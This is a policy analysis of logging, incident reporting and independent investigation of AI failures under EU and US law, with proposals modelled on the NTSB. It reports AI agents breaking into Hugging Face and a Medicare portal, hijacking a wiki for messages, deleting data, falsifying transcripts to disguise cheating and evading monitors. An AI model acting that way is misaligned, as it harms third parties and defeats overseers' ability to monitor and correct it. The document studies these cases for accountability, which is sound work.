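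Nian and colleagues rank digital signatures above hash chains because an outsider can verify a signed record without relying on the system that wrote it. But if the airline holds the signing key, it can rewrite the log and sign it again, so the signature only protects the record from people who don't have the key. A copy held outside the airline also protects the record from the airline itself.

### False, missing and unexplained entries

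A hash chain protects an entry only once it is in the log, so it will preserve an entry that was false from the start. Knight's software marked its short sales as ordinary sales when it sent them, and a chain would have preserved those labels. In the Hugging Face case, a chain with an outside copy could have exposed an agent that altered a stored entry, but not one that gave the logging software a false result. The logging software therefore has to run where the agent can't reach it and get its information directly from the tools.

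A chain can't show that the log is complete either. If somebody deletes entry 2, the deletion is detectable because entry 3 doesn't follow from entry 1. But if the agent reaches the reservation system by a route that bypasses the logging software, its actions there leave no gap in the chain. A chain also can't show why the agent acted. It can prove that a stored chain of thought is unchanged, but the model may have left out of that text what influenced its decision.

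Records from the systems that receive an agent's requests can fill some of the gaps in the agent's own log. In the airline example, the reservation system and the payment company would each have a record of what the agent asked them to do. If the payment company has a record of two refunds and the agent's log lists only one, the log is incomplete. Hugging Face could identify OpenAI's internal service in this way, and Services Australia could check OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach.

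Records from the systems that receive an agent's actions are valuable because somebody else keeps them, usually with no interest in protecting the agent's developer. However, they cover only what reached the receiving system, not the instructions behind it. They are much easier to match with the agent's log if both sides store the same action number and keep their clocks synchronised.

### Official guidance in 2026

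In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its Logging Reference Architecture, a guide to how federal agencies should collect and store logs. Agencies had until 18 November to submit their logging plans, according to ExecutiveGov. CISA wrote the guide mainly to help agencies catch and investigate hackers, but most of its advice applies just as well to AI agents.

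CISA's main point is that collecting logs doesn't make them usable. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, a log can be useless in an incident if entries arrive late, lack important details, have unreliable time stamps or survive only as summaries. CISA wants agencies to decide which logs must be searchable immediately, which can move to cheaper storage, and which must be protected from any change because they may be needed as evidence. It also wants agencies to treat the logging system as a target, since an attacker who controls it can corrupt the evidence.

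Under a sensible CISA rule, agencies should treat the output of AI that reads logs as derived data, not as a record of events. They should also preserve the link to the original entries so that people can check and challenge the output. In the Hugging Face review, for instance, a reader who had only Sol's summaries would have missed that one agent's action was deceptive.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance for the US government, held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. More than 400 people took part, and NIST published the findings as Internal Report 8621. Participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk. ExecutiveGov reported that conventional monitoring of networks and devices may also miss malicious instructions to a model or a change in its behaviour, and that investigators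 may struggle to reproduce an incident.

The participants also discussed who holds the evidence, since a customer's records may be spread among the model's developer, a reseller and a cloud provider. They wanted contracts to include audit rights, a duty to notify customers of incidents and commitments about evidence. A government department or a large bank could probably negotiate such terms, but Lemkin, on a $25 monthly plan, could not.

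NIST plans to update its guides to incident response and possibly log management. It also plans voluntary principles for incidents in which highly capable agents go beyond their assigned task during training or testing, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did. It has set no deadlines. Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector* notes that the existing log-management guide has had no meaningful update in two decades.

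### Costs and resistance

American federal agencies have already tried to keep many more logs. After several lacked the logs to investigate the SolarWinds hack and similar cases, the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies in 2021 to keep priority logs in searchable storage for 12 months and in cheaper storage for another 18. By the August 2023 deadline, 20 of 23 agencies had not met the required standard, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). Agencies cited a lack of staff as one difficulty.

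In May 2026 OMB replaced these rules with a baseline that requires agencies to keep searchable logs for six months and retrievable ones for twelve. Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026) reported that OMB had concluded that keeping vast quantities of data "without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

Storing the text of agent transcripts is fairly cheap. At about six characters a word, a transcript of 1.5 million words takes up roughly 9 megabytes, so 1,300 of them would need

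1,300 × 9 megabytes ≈ 12 gigabytes,

which fits on an ordinary memory stick. Copies of the files and databases an agent worked on can take far more space, and a large developer has millions of transcripts. Reading the records can also be expensive, as OpenAI's search of its own runs showed. Nian and colleagues reply that companies can record selectively, based on the rules they will need to check. This works for known rules, but Anthropic found the false police tip only because it had kept transcripts that nobody had expected to need.

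Privacy is a harder problem because the prompts and tool results that investigators need often contain personal information. Ezell and colleagues recommend using anonymous identifiers in logs and redacting incident reports. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer normally stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in these cases, and suggest restricting who qualifies for these agreements.

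Removing a customer's message from a hash chain would break the chain, so companies usually store the message elsewhere and put only its fingerprint in the chain. They can then delete the message and leave the chain intact, though nobody can read the message afterward. If the message is short, the software also needs to add random characters before calculating the fingerprint, because otherwise somebody could try likely messages until one matched. Nian and colleagues mention methods of this kind but concede that they haven't shown which ones protect privacy while keeping enough detail for an audit.

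Developers also want to protect trade secrets, such as how they train a model or write its harness. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection. METR and Redwood's visits to OpenAI show that this can work, although OpenAI kept control over what the two organizations could publish.

Record-keeping also affects the people who work with agents. Shi and DiFranzo cite Chappidi and colleagues (2025), who found that keeping records for accountability can change how an organisation works, raise fears of surveillance and provoke resistance. A log of every approval an agent receives also shows how quickly each employee approves requests, and a manager could use it to rank employees. Those who expect this may stop writing down their doubts.

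Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving different readers separate views of the same record, which would help somewhat. An employee's manager could see that somebody had approved an action, while only an investigator could see who approved it and how fast. But the company would still decide who counts as an investigator, and in a case like Cigna's, outsiders most need to see the approval times.

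## European and American rules on logs and incident reports

Most advice on better logs is voluntary for private companies. The EU's AI Act (2024) makes some of it compulsory, but mainly for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. They also include AI used as a safety component in products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I).

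Few of the systems that failed in the earlier cases would have counted as high-risk, even under the EU's AI Act. Annex III doesn't list share trading or writing code. It includes AI that prices health insurance or assesses people's eligibility for public health care, but doesn't clearly include a private insurer's tool for refusing claims. Cigna's lookup table might not count as AI, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. Cars come under separate EU vehicle rules, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to them, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

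### Logs, oversight and documentation

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The log must cover events that help people spot dangerous situations or major changes to the system, and that let the provider and the deployer monitor it. Beyond that, the provider mostly decides what to record. The article lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. That log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result.

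A company that sells applicant-screening software could therefore log every application and every score, but not whether a recruiter ever opened the rejected applications. A strict regulator might object that an employer can't monitor the system properly with such a log, but Article 12 doesn't mention recording whether a recruiter opened an application. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI work together. Many serious failures happen because people are confused about who was supposed to do what, or don't carry out the oversight assigned to them, and these logs don't capture that.

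Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. If this rule had applied to the incidents that AI companies discovered late in 2026, it would have preserved the logs for most of them, but not for the 19 visa applications that Claude filed more than a year before anyone noticed.

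The provider must also write technical documentation and keep it for ten years. It must describe how the provider built and tested the system, how well the system performs and how people can oversee it. An investigator who arrives a year after a failure may find this documentation but no record of what the system did.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The deployer must give this job to people with the training, competence and authority to do it. Ben Green's doubt about human oversight applies here too, because a person can have all of these powers and still miss the system's mistakes.

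### Later start dates and missing standards

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for Annex I products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by the new dates are mostly exempt until their providers change the design significantly.

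The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late, according to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These standards turn general duties into detailed specifications, and regulators presume that a provider who follows an officially recognised standard complies with the law. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, have worked on a standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970. Without such a standard, a provider has to guess which events a regulator will later consider relevant.

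### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
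- serious harm to property or the environment.

A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The final deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the provider can meet the deadline with an incomplete report and send the rest later. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. For an accident like Lemkin's, this rule could preserve the setup that an investigator would need for a rerun.

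The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many terms in the definition vague or undefined. The European Commission published draft guidance on these terms in September 2025. Article 73 isn't in the chapter that the Omnibus postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it will probably have little effect before then.

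Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, already have a separate reporting duty. Article 55 covers models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their providers must track, document and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Reporting an incident does not count as admitting wrongdoing.

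A voluntary code of practice turns "undue delay" into numbers of days. OpenAI has signed it.

| Type of incident | First report under Article 73 | First report under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

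An early test came when OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board for two months, writing about 18,000 posts, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but wouldn't say when, so outsiders can't judge whether the delay was undue. It also isn't clear that OpenAI had to file one. As TNW notes, nobody had shown any measurable harm, and the code sets no deadline for reporting unintended model behavior that does no damage.

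### When a claimant can't get the logs

A person injured by a product needs evidence for a claim, and an incident report to a regulator may not provide it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes such claims easier. It covers software, including AI, and holds manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not negligent. Member states must apply it to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

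Suppose a robot lawnmower sold in 2027 leaves a lawn in Seville, crosses a path and cuts a neighbour's foot. The neighbour, Lucía, wants compensation for her injury and lost earnings. The mower sends its sensor data to the manufacturer.

Lucía first has to give the court enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as hospital records and photographs of the mower's tracks. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, but must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer has the log and doesn't hand it over, the court must presume that the mower was defective. Lucía doesn't have to show that the manufacturer hid the log deliberately. This would have helped the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case, because Tesla had said it didn't have data that their expert later recovered.

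A log that no longer exists is harder to deal with. The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has. If the manufacturer deleted the log in a routine clear-out before Lucía complained, it arguably isn't withholding anything. She would then need one of three other arguments:

- The mower broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging.
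- It obviously malfunctioned during normal use, for example by driving off the lawn.
- The technology is so complex that proving the defect would be excessively difficult, and a defect is at least likely.

Even with a presumption of defect, Lucía must prove that she was injured and normally that the defect caused the injury. The court will presume causation if the injury is typical of the defect, and a cut foot is fairly typical of a mower that strays onto a path. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption, perhaps by proving that her neighbour had moved the boundary wire.

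Lucía generally has three years to sue once she knows about the injury, the defect and who is responsible. The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for six months, so even a manufacturer that does this could delete them long before her time to sue runs out. She should therefore ask it in writing, as soon as she can, to preserve them.

The directive would help few of the other victims in the earlier cases. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work, so the directive wouldn't cover Lemkin's business database, van Terheyden's $350 blood test or the break-in at Hugging Face.

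### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, and the main state laws cover only developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law does not prescribe particular standards for these frameworks, so a company can comply by explaining the measures it takes, even if they are minimal.

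Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law recognises only four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
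- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Before passing California's AI safety bill, lawmakers limited the duty to report hacking to cases with physical harm, as San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* reported, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Large developers must send the state summaries of how they assessed the risks from models they use internally, but the summaries are confidential.

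SB 53 does not require outside audits either. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required them every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. An earlier version of the bill required reports even when serious harm was only possible, but the final law uses California's definition of an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also uses it, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They argue that this definition defeats the purpose of reporting, because a company often can't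 tell whether a model was deceptive or increased the risk until somebody has investigated. They also criticise limits on what state officials can pass on about companies' internal use of AI, because information that stays in an Illinois agency is of little use to federal national security officials.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

In California, whether the attack had to be reported depends on the definition of a critical safety incident. The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could cover it. At a state hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold".

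Arnold and Llerena had called the matter unclear in July, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence of deception became stronger on 26 August, when Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts and tried to make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI says the falsification it saw didn't affect the logs its monitors use, which would make it harder to show that the agents subverted its monitoring. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI had designed this test to elicit hacking, not deception.

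The requirement that the incident show a materially higher catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack was too far removed from mass casualties. But California's *SB 53* lists cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control, among the ways a catastrophe could arise. The attack involved both, on a much smaller scale. Snow's answer was reasonable given what the public knew at the time, but the August findings make it more doubtful. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

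OpenAI told the European Commission about the attack before announcing it on 21 July, according to officials cited in Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. OpenAI had learned of its own role only the day before, so it was well within the code's five-day deadline. The officials called the briefing voluntary, and lawyers still disagree about whether the law required a report.

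The disagreement is mainly about when a model is "placed on the market", which the Act defines as a company first making it available in the EU. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before then. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European policy institute cep, argues that the exclusion therefore covers the test.

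A Commission official takes the opposite view, saying that the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relays reporting by Euronews. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which hardly describes an accidental escape. MLex (2026) reported that the uncertainty has led some lawmakers and legal experts to ask whether the EU should update the Act.

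Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the attack, but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported. The best reason for this conclusion may be that a small share of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. If OpenAI had tested only the experimental model, it would have had a much stronger argument that the Act didn't apply, even though Hugging Face would have suffered much the same break-in.

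The attack might also fall outside the legal definition of a serious incident. Nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed, so the Commission would have to show serious harm to property or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection. The code of practice has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which fits the attack better, but the code is voluntary and can't widen the legal definition.

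Data protection law imposes a separate duty to report, with no exception for AI tests. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that organisations must report a breach of personal data even when there is no human attacker. The organisation that controls the data must notify the authorities within 72 hours. If the agents had exposed personal data that Hugging Face controlled, Hugging Face, not OpenAI, would have had to report it.

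The Commission is using powers it gained in August to pursue the matter. On August 29, the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

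By late November it had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These questions should bring out facts that a short report would omit. However, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation.

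None of these duties would clearly have applied to the warnings before the attack. When OpenAI's staff saw agents using a message board in May and June, the agents hadn't yet harmed anyone outside the company. A report then could have done far more good than one in late July.

### No deadline for stopping a system

The AI Act, the liability directive and SB 53 don't require a company to prove how quickly it could stop a failing system. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system but sets no time limit. A stop button that staff reach after five minutes would still count, though five minutes would have been far too slow at Knight. The EU's five-second limit for trading alerts is much stricter.

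A regulator could still use Article 14 to ask how quickly a person can stop a system. The provider must make oversight effective and suit it to the system's risks and autonomy, and nobody can effectively oversee a system that does all its damage before they can stop it. On this reading, a provider would need evidence of how long stopping the system takes, such as the results of drills. But the regulator would have to argue for this reading, and the provider could reply that the Act mentions no such test.

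The reporting deadlines don't solve this problem. They generally start when a company discovers an incident, so a company that rarely reads its logs has a later deadline than one that reads them every day. OpenAI took 83 days to notice that its agent had broken into the Australian Medicare portal. Under a 15-day deadline that started at discovery, it could have reported the break-in on time 98 days after it happened.

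Fast failures that involve several systems may be especially hard to report. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes an incident through one event. It cites the 2010 flash crash and German fuel prices, which rose as pricing algorithms responded to one another without any explicit agreement. In such cases each provider could say, perhaps correctly, that its own system hadn't malfunctioned.

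According to Arnold and Llerena, the American state laws require reports to include little more than the date and a brief summary. The two write that such a report about the Hugging Face attack would probably omit, among other details, how long OpenAI took to discover the break-in, how long it then took to contain it, and whether its own monitoring had detected anything.

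## Who should investigate AI incidents, and with what powers

The reports these laws require come from the company whose system failed. After a plane crash in the United States, the airline has to report too, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then sends its own investigators. Several reforms proposed in 2026 would create something similar for AI.

### How the NTSB works

Congress has charged the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. The NTSB determines the probable causes and recommends ways to prevent another accident, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

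The NTSB can subpoena documents and witnesses, and the operator of a crashed aircraft must preserve the wreckage and records. An NTSB investigation normally has priority over those of other federal agencies, but the FBI takes the lead if the crash looks like a deliberate crime.

The people who know most about an aircraft usually work for its manufacturer or the airline. The NTSB therefore names these companies as parties to the investigation, and they lend it engineers and data. They can't send lawyers or anyone representing insurers or people claiming compensation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation safety regulator, also takes part, but the NTSB runs the investigation and determines the cause. PolicyRisk points out that this independence is critical because the FAA's own failures may have contributed to a crash. In the METR and Redwood review of the Hugging Face attack,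 by contrast, the company under investigation largely set the terms.

The NTSB publishes its findings and most of the evidence behind them, but it can't punish anyone or enforce its recommendations. It has recommended several times over two decades requiring ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. The FAA still hadn't required it when the NTSB's chair testified to the Senate about the January 2025 midair collision that killed 67 people near Washington, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. The NTSB (2026) later told lawmakers that a bill responding to the collision wouldn't require it either.

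### Finding facts without assigning blame

People are more likely to admit a mistake to an investigator who can't punish them for it. An investigator who doesn't have to prove guilt can also examine causes that no court would convict anyone for. In Tempe, for example, the NTSB listed Arizona's weak supervision of testing alongside the failures of Vasquez and Uber.

Federal law reinforces this separation by barring the NTSB's conclusions about cause from civil suits for damages, although courts can admit its investigators' factual reports. An injured person who sues may therefore have to pay experts to establish again what the NTSB has already found. In Bovens's terms, the NTSB resembles an ombudsman, who exposes a failure and leaves others to act on it, but the jurors who could award damages are not allowed to consider its conclusions.

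This problem could be worse for AI. After a plane crash, the plaintiffs' experts can often examine the wreckage once the NTSB releases it. After an incident like the Hugging Face attack, most of the evidence is data on the developer's servers. Whoever investigates an AI incident should therefore publish as much of the factual record as they safely can, and ensure that the developer keeps the rest long enough for a court to request it.

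### The proposals of 2026

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB. In a September article in *The Guardian*, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they wrote that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The agency they propose could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR.

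Arnold and Llerena also propose some protection for developers. The agency would investigate only when clear triggers are met, limit its investigation to the incident, and protect certain confidential information. Its investigation would take priority, so that a company wouldn't face several investigations of the same facts. However, the NTSB has priority only over other federal agencies, and a similar rule might not have spared OpenAI from investigation by state attorneys general.

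GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, made seven recommendations in September, mostly about the steps before and after an investigation:

1. Make companies report near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
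6. Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix the failure, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

Several of these would have helped in the Hugging Face case. The first two would have covered the warnings OpenAI's staff saw in May and June. The fourth might have shortened the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible.

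METR's proposal describes the access that investigators need. According to The Decoder, they should be able to:

- run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct the incident
- interview staff
- search the training data with an AI model, for example to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training.

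For deeper investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers retrain a model without part of its training data and see how it behaves. If the new model no longer attacks other systems, the removed data probably contributed to the problem. Repeating a large training run would be very expensive, so investigators might have to use a smaller model or a shorter stage of training.

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had interviews and many transcripts, but they couldn't run the experimental model or trace the behaviour to its training. The transcripts covered only the circumstances that arose, so without that access the investigators couldn't answer one of METR's more important questions, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

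In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) wants Congress itself to investigate. He wants the government to evaluate systemic failures with a view to regulation. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but the majority party normally controls them. According to The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, House Democrats, who were in the minority, sent the two companies two letters in August with a total of 51 signatures. Because the letters were not subpoenas, the companies could decide how much to answer.

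Arnold and Llerena, GovAI and METR all want people outside the company to investigate serious incidents, although METR would also accept a thorough outside review of the company's own investigation. They differ more on whether cooperation should be compulsory. METR asks AI companies to cooperate, whereas Arnold and Llerena want an investigator that a company can't refuse.

The proposals also differ on when an investigation should start and how far it should go. GovAI would have independent investigators examine serious near misses as well as incidents. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate only the worst in depth. That seems realistic, because METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions by May 2026. Arnold and Llerena's rule that an investigation should keep to the incident would prevent open-ended searches of a company's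 files. But the cause of an attack in July may lie in a training run months earlier, so the rule would have to let investigators trace causes back that far.

Some states may act before Congress does. Fox-Sowell's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a framework the Aspen Institute has proposed for states to investigate AI incidents. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. An enforcement unit looks for violations, so companies will probably be more guarded with it than with a body like the NTSB.

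### The federal guidance of 16 October

The federal government has so far published advice on how companies should investigate themselves. NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Companies that deploy such agents may use them too.

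"Super intelligence", or SI, here means AI. A recent executive order told federal agencies to use the term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the guidance applies to agents that companies already have.

Under the guidance, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. These limits may be explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures that define the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident, although the risk of one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

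These definitions are much broader than California's. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a control incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. OpenAI would therefore have had an incident to report in late May, when its staff saw an agent gaining unauthorized internet access, more than six weeks before the attack.

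The exclusion of attackers is harder to apply. If somebody hides instructions in an email and an agent follows them, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. Hoefer thinks this is a careful distinction, and the two kinds of event do need different repairs. But as with California's definition, a company may not know which kind it has before an investigation, so it would be better to report first and classify later. In July, many agents acted on messages from other agents, and how to treat such cases is also debatable. The definition covers "one or more" agents, so it is sensible to treat the whole group as a single incident.

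According to the National Law Review, the agencies want companies to preserve, as far as an investigation needs them:

- the model's weights and intermediate versions from training
- the environments in which the agents ran
- logs from the test environment and the network
- actions and tool calls that the system rejected
- tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs from which an investigator can reconstruct what each agent did, including its written reasoning.

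With this list, the Hugging Face investigators would have had the time stamps and working model they lacked. The agencies also advise companies to verify key facts with people and cross-check them with models from another family, but those investigators relied on Sol.

Companies should also shut down the affected agents, pause similar ones and check that their controls work before starting again. They can do this by replaying the incident to see whether the improved controls would have caught it. If the incident happened during training, the company should take care that its repair doesn't reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. For example, a model that loses points only when a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor.

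The guidance is voluntary and doesn't create an outside investigator. The National Law Review still expects its practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, which would give them some force in court. It also notes that the agencies don't address legal privilege, which can protect communications with lawyers from disclosure. To preserve that protection, it advises companies to have their lawyers direct investigations where appropriate. This is sensible advice for a company, but it could keep a candid account of the failure from everyone else.

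A cofounder of the security company Mitiga complains in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that none of the organisations harmed in 2026 belonged to the guidance's main audience. This is a little unfair, because the agencies do tell developers to notify affected parties and share timelines and transcripts with them. But they give little help to a company that discovers somebody else's agent in its systems. He also objects that the layers the agencies recommend monitoring don't include accounts and access tokens. This omission seems more serious, because the agent that deleted PocketOS's data used an access token, and the company that receives an agent's commands often holds the records of such tokens.

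### The reporting process and the bills in Congress

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up on 4 October, is supposed to turn this advice into a reporting system. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force said companies had to report incidents and repair the harm. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force described this as a national security obligation, but mentions no enforcement mechanism or penalty. Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) says more cautiously that the task force "called on" companies to disclose incidents. That is probably closer to the legal position, since a task force can't create a legal duty just by announcing one.

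In mid-October the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The task force's recommendations are due by 1 February 2027, 120 days after it was created. Clayton's phrase "cop on the beat" suggests a body that enforces rules, so the administration may not intend to follow the NTSB in separating fact-finding from blame.

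Two bills in the House of Representatives would partly address how AI incidents are handled. The AI Incident Reporting Act, by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Commerce Department designate the most dangerous models. Their developers would have seven days after discovering dangerous activity to report it, and could add details later. For the most serious incidents, the department would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours. Moran's announcement, published in the Gladewater Mirror as *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, includes attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown among the reportable events, with no requirement that anyone be hurt. The announcement does not mention independent investigations.

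The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September, is closer to an audit law. It would require NIST to write standards for organisations that deploy agents, including how to keep verifying what agents do on their systems, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). These bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

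### Whether penalties discourage disclosure

A candid report helps people prevent the next incident, but as Hoefer notes, it also helps a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor prove what the company knew and when. Companies that expect reports to be used against them may write less or look less hard for incidents.

Suppose a company cares only about fines. It will disclose an incident that outsiders don't know about if

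fine after disclosure < chance of exposure × fine after concealment.

If the company puts the chance of exposure at 10 percent and would pay a $10 million penalty for concealment, it will disclose only if disclosure costs less than $1 million. With a maximum penalty of $1 million, as in California, disclosure would have to cost less than $100,000. Real companies also worry about their reputations, and employees sometimes talk to journalists. By this calculation, though, a safe harbour will do little unless the penalty for concealment is large or outsiders have a fair chance of finding out.

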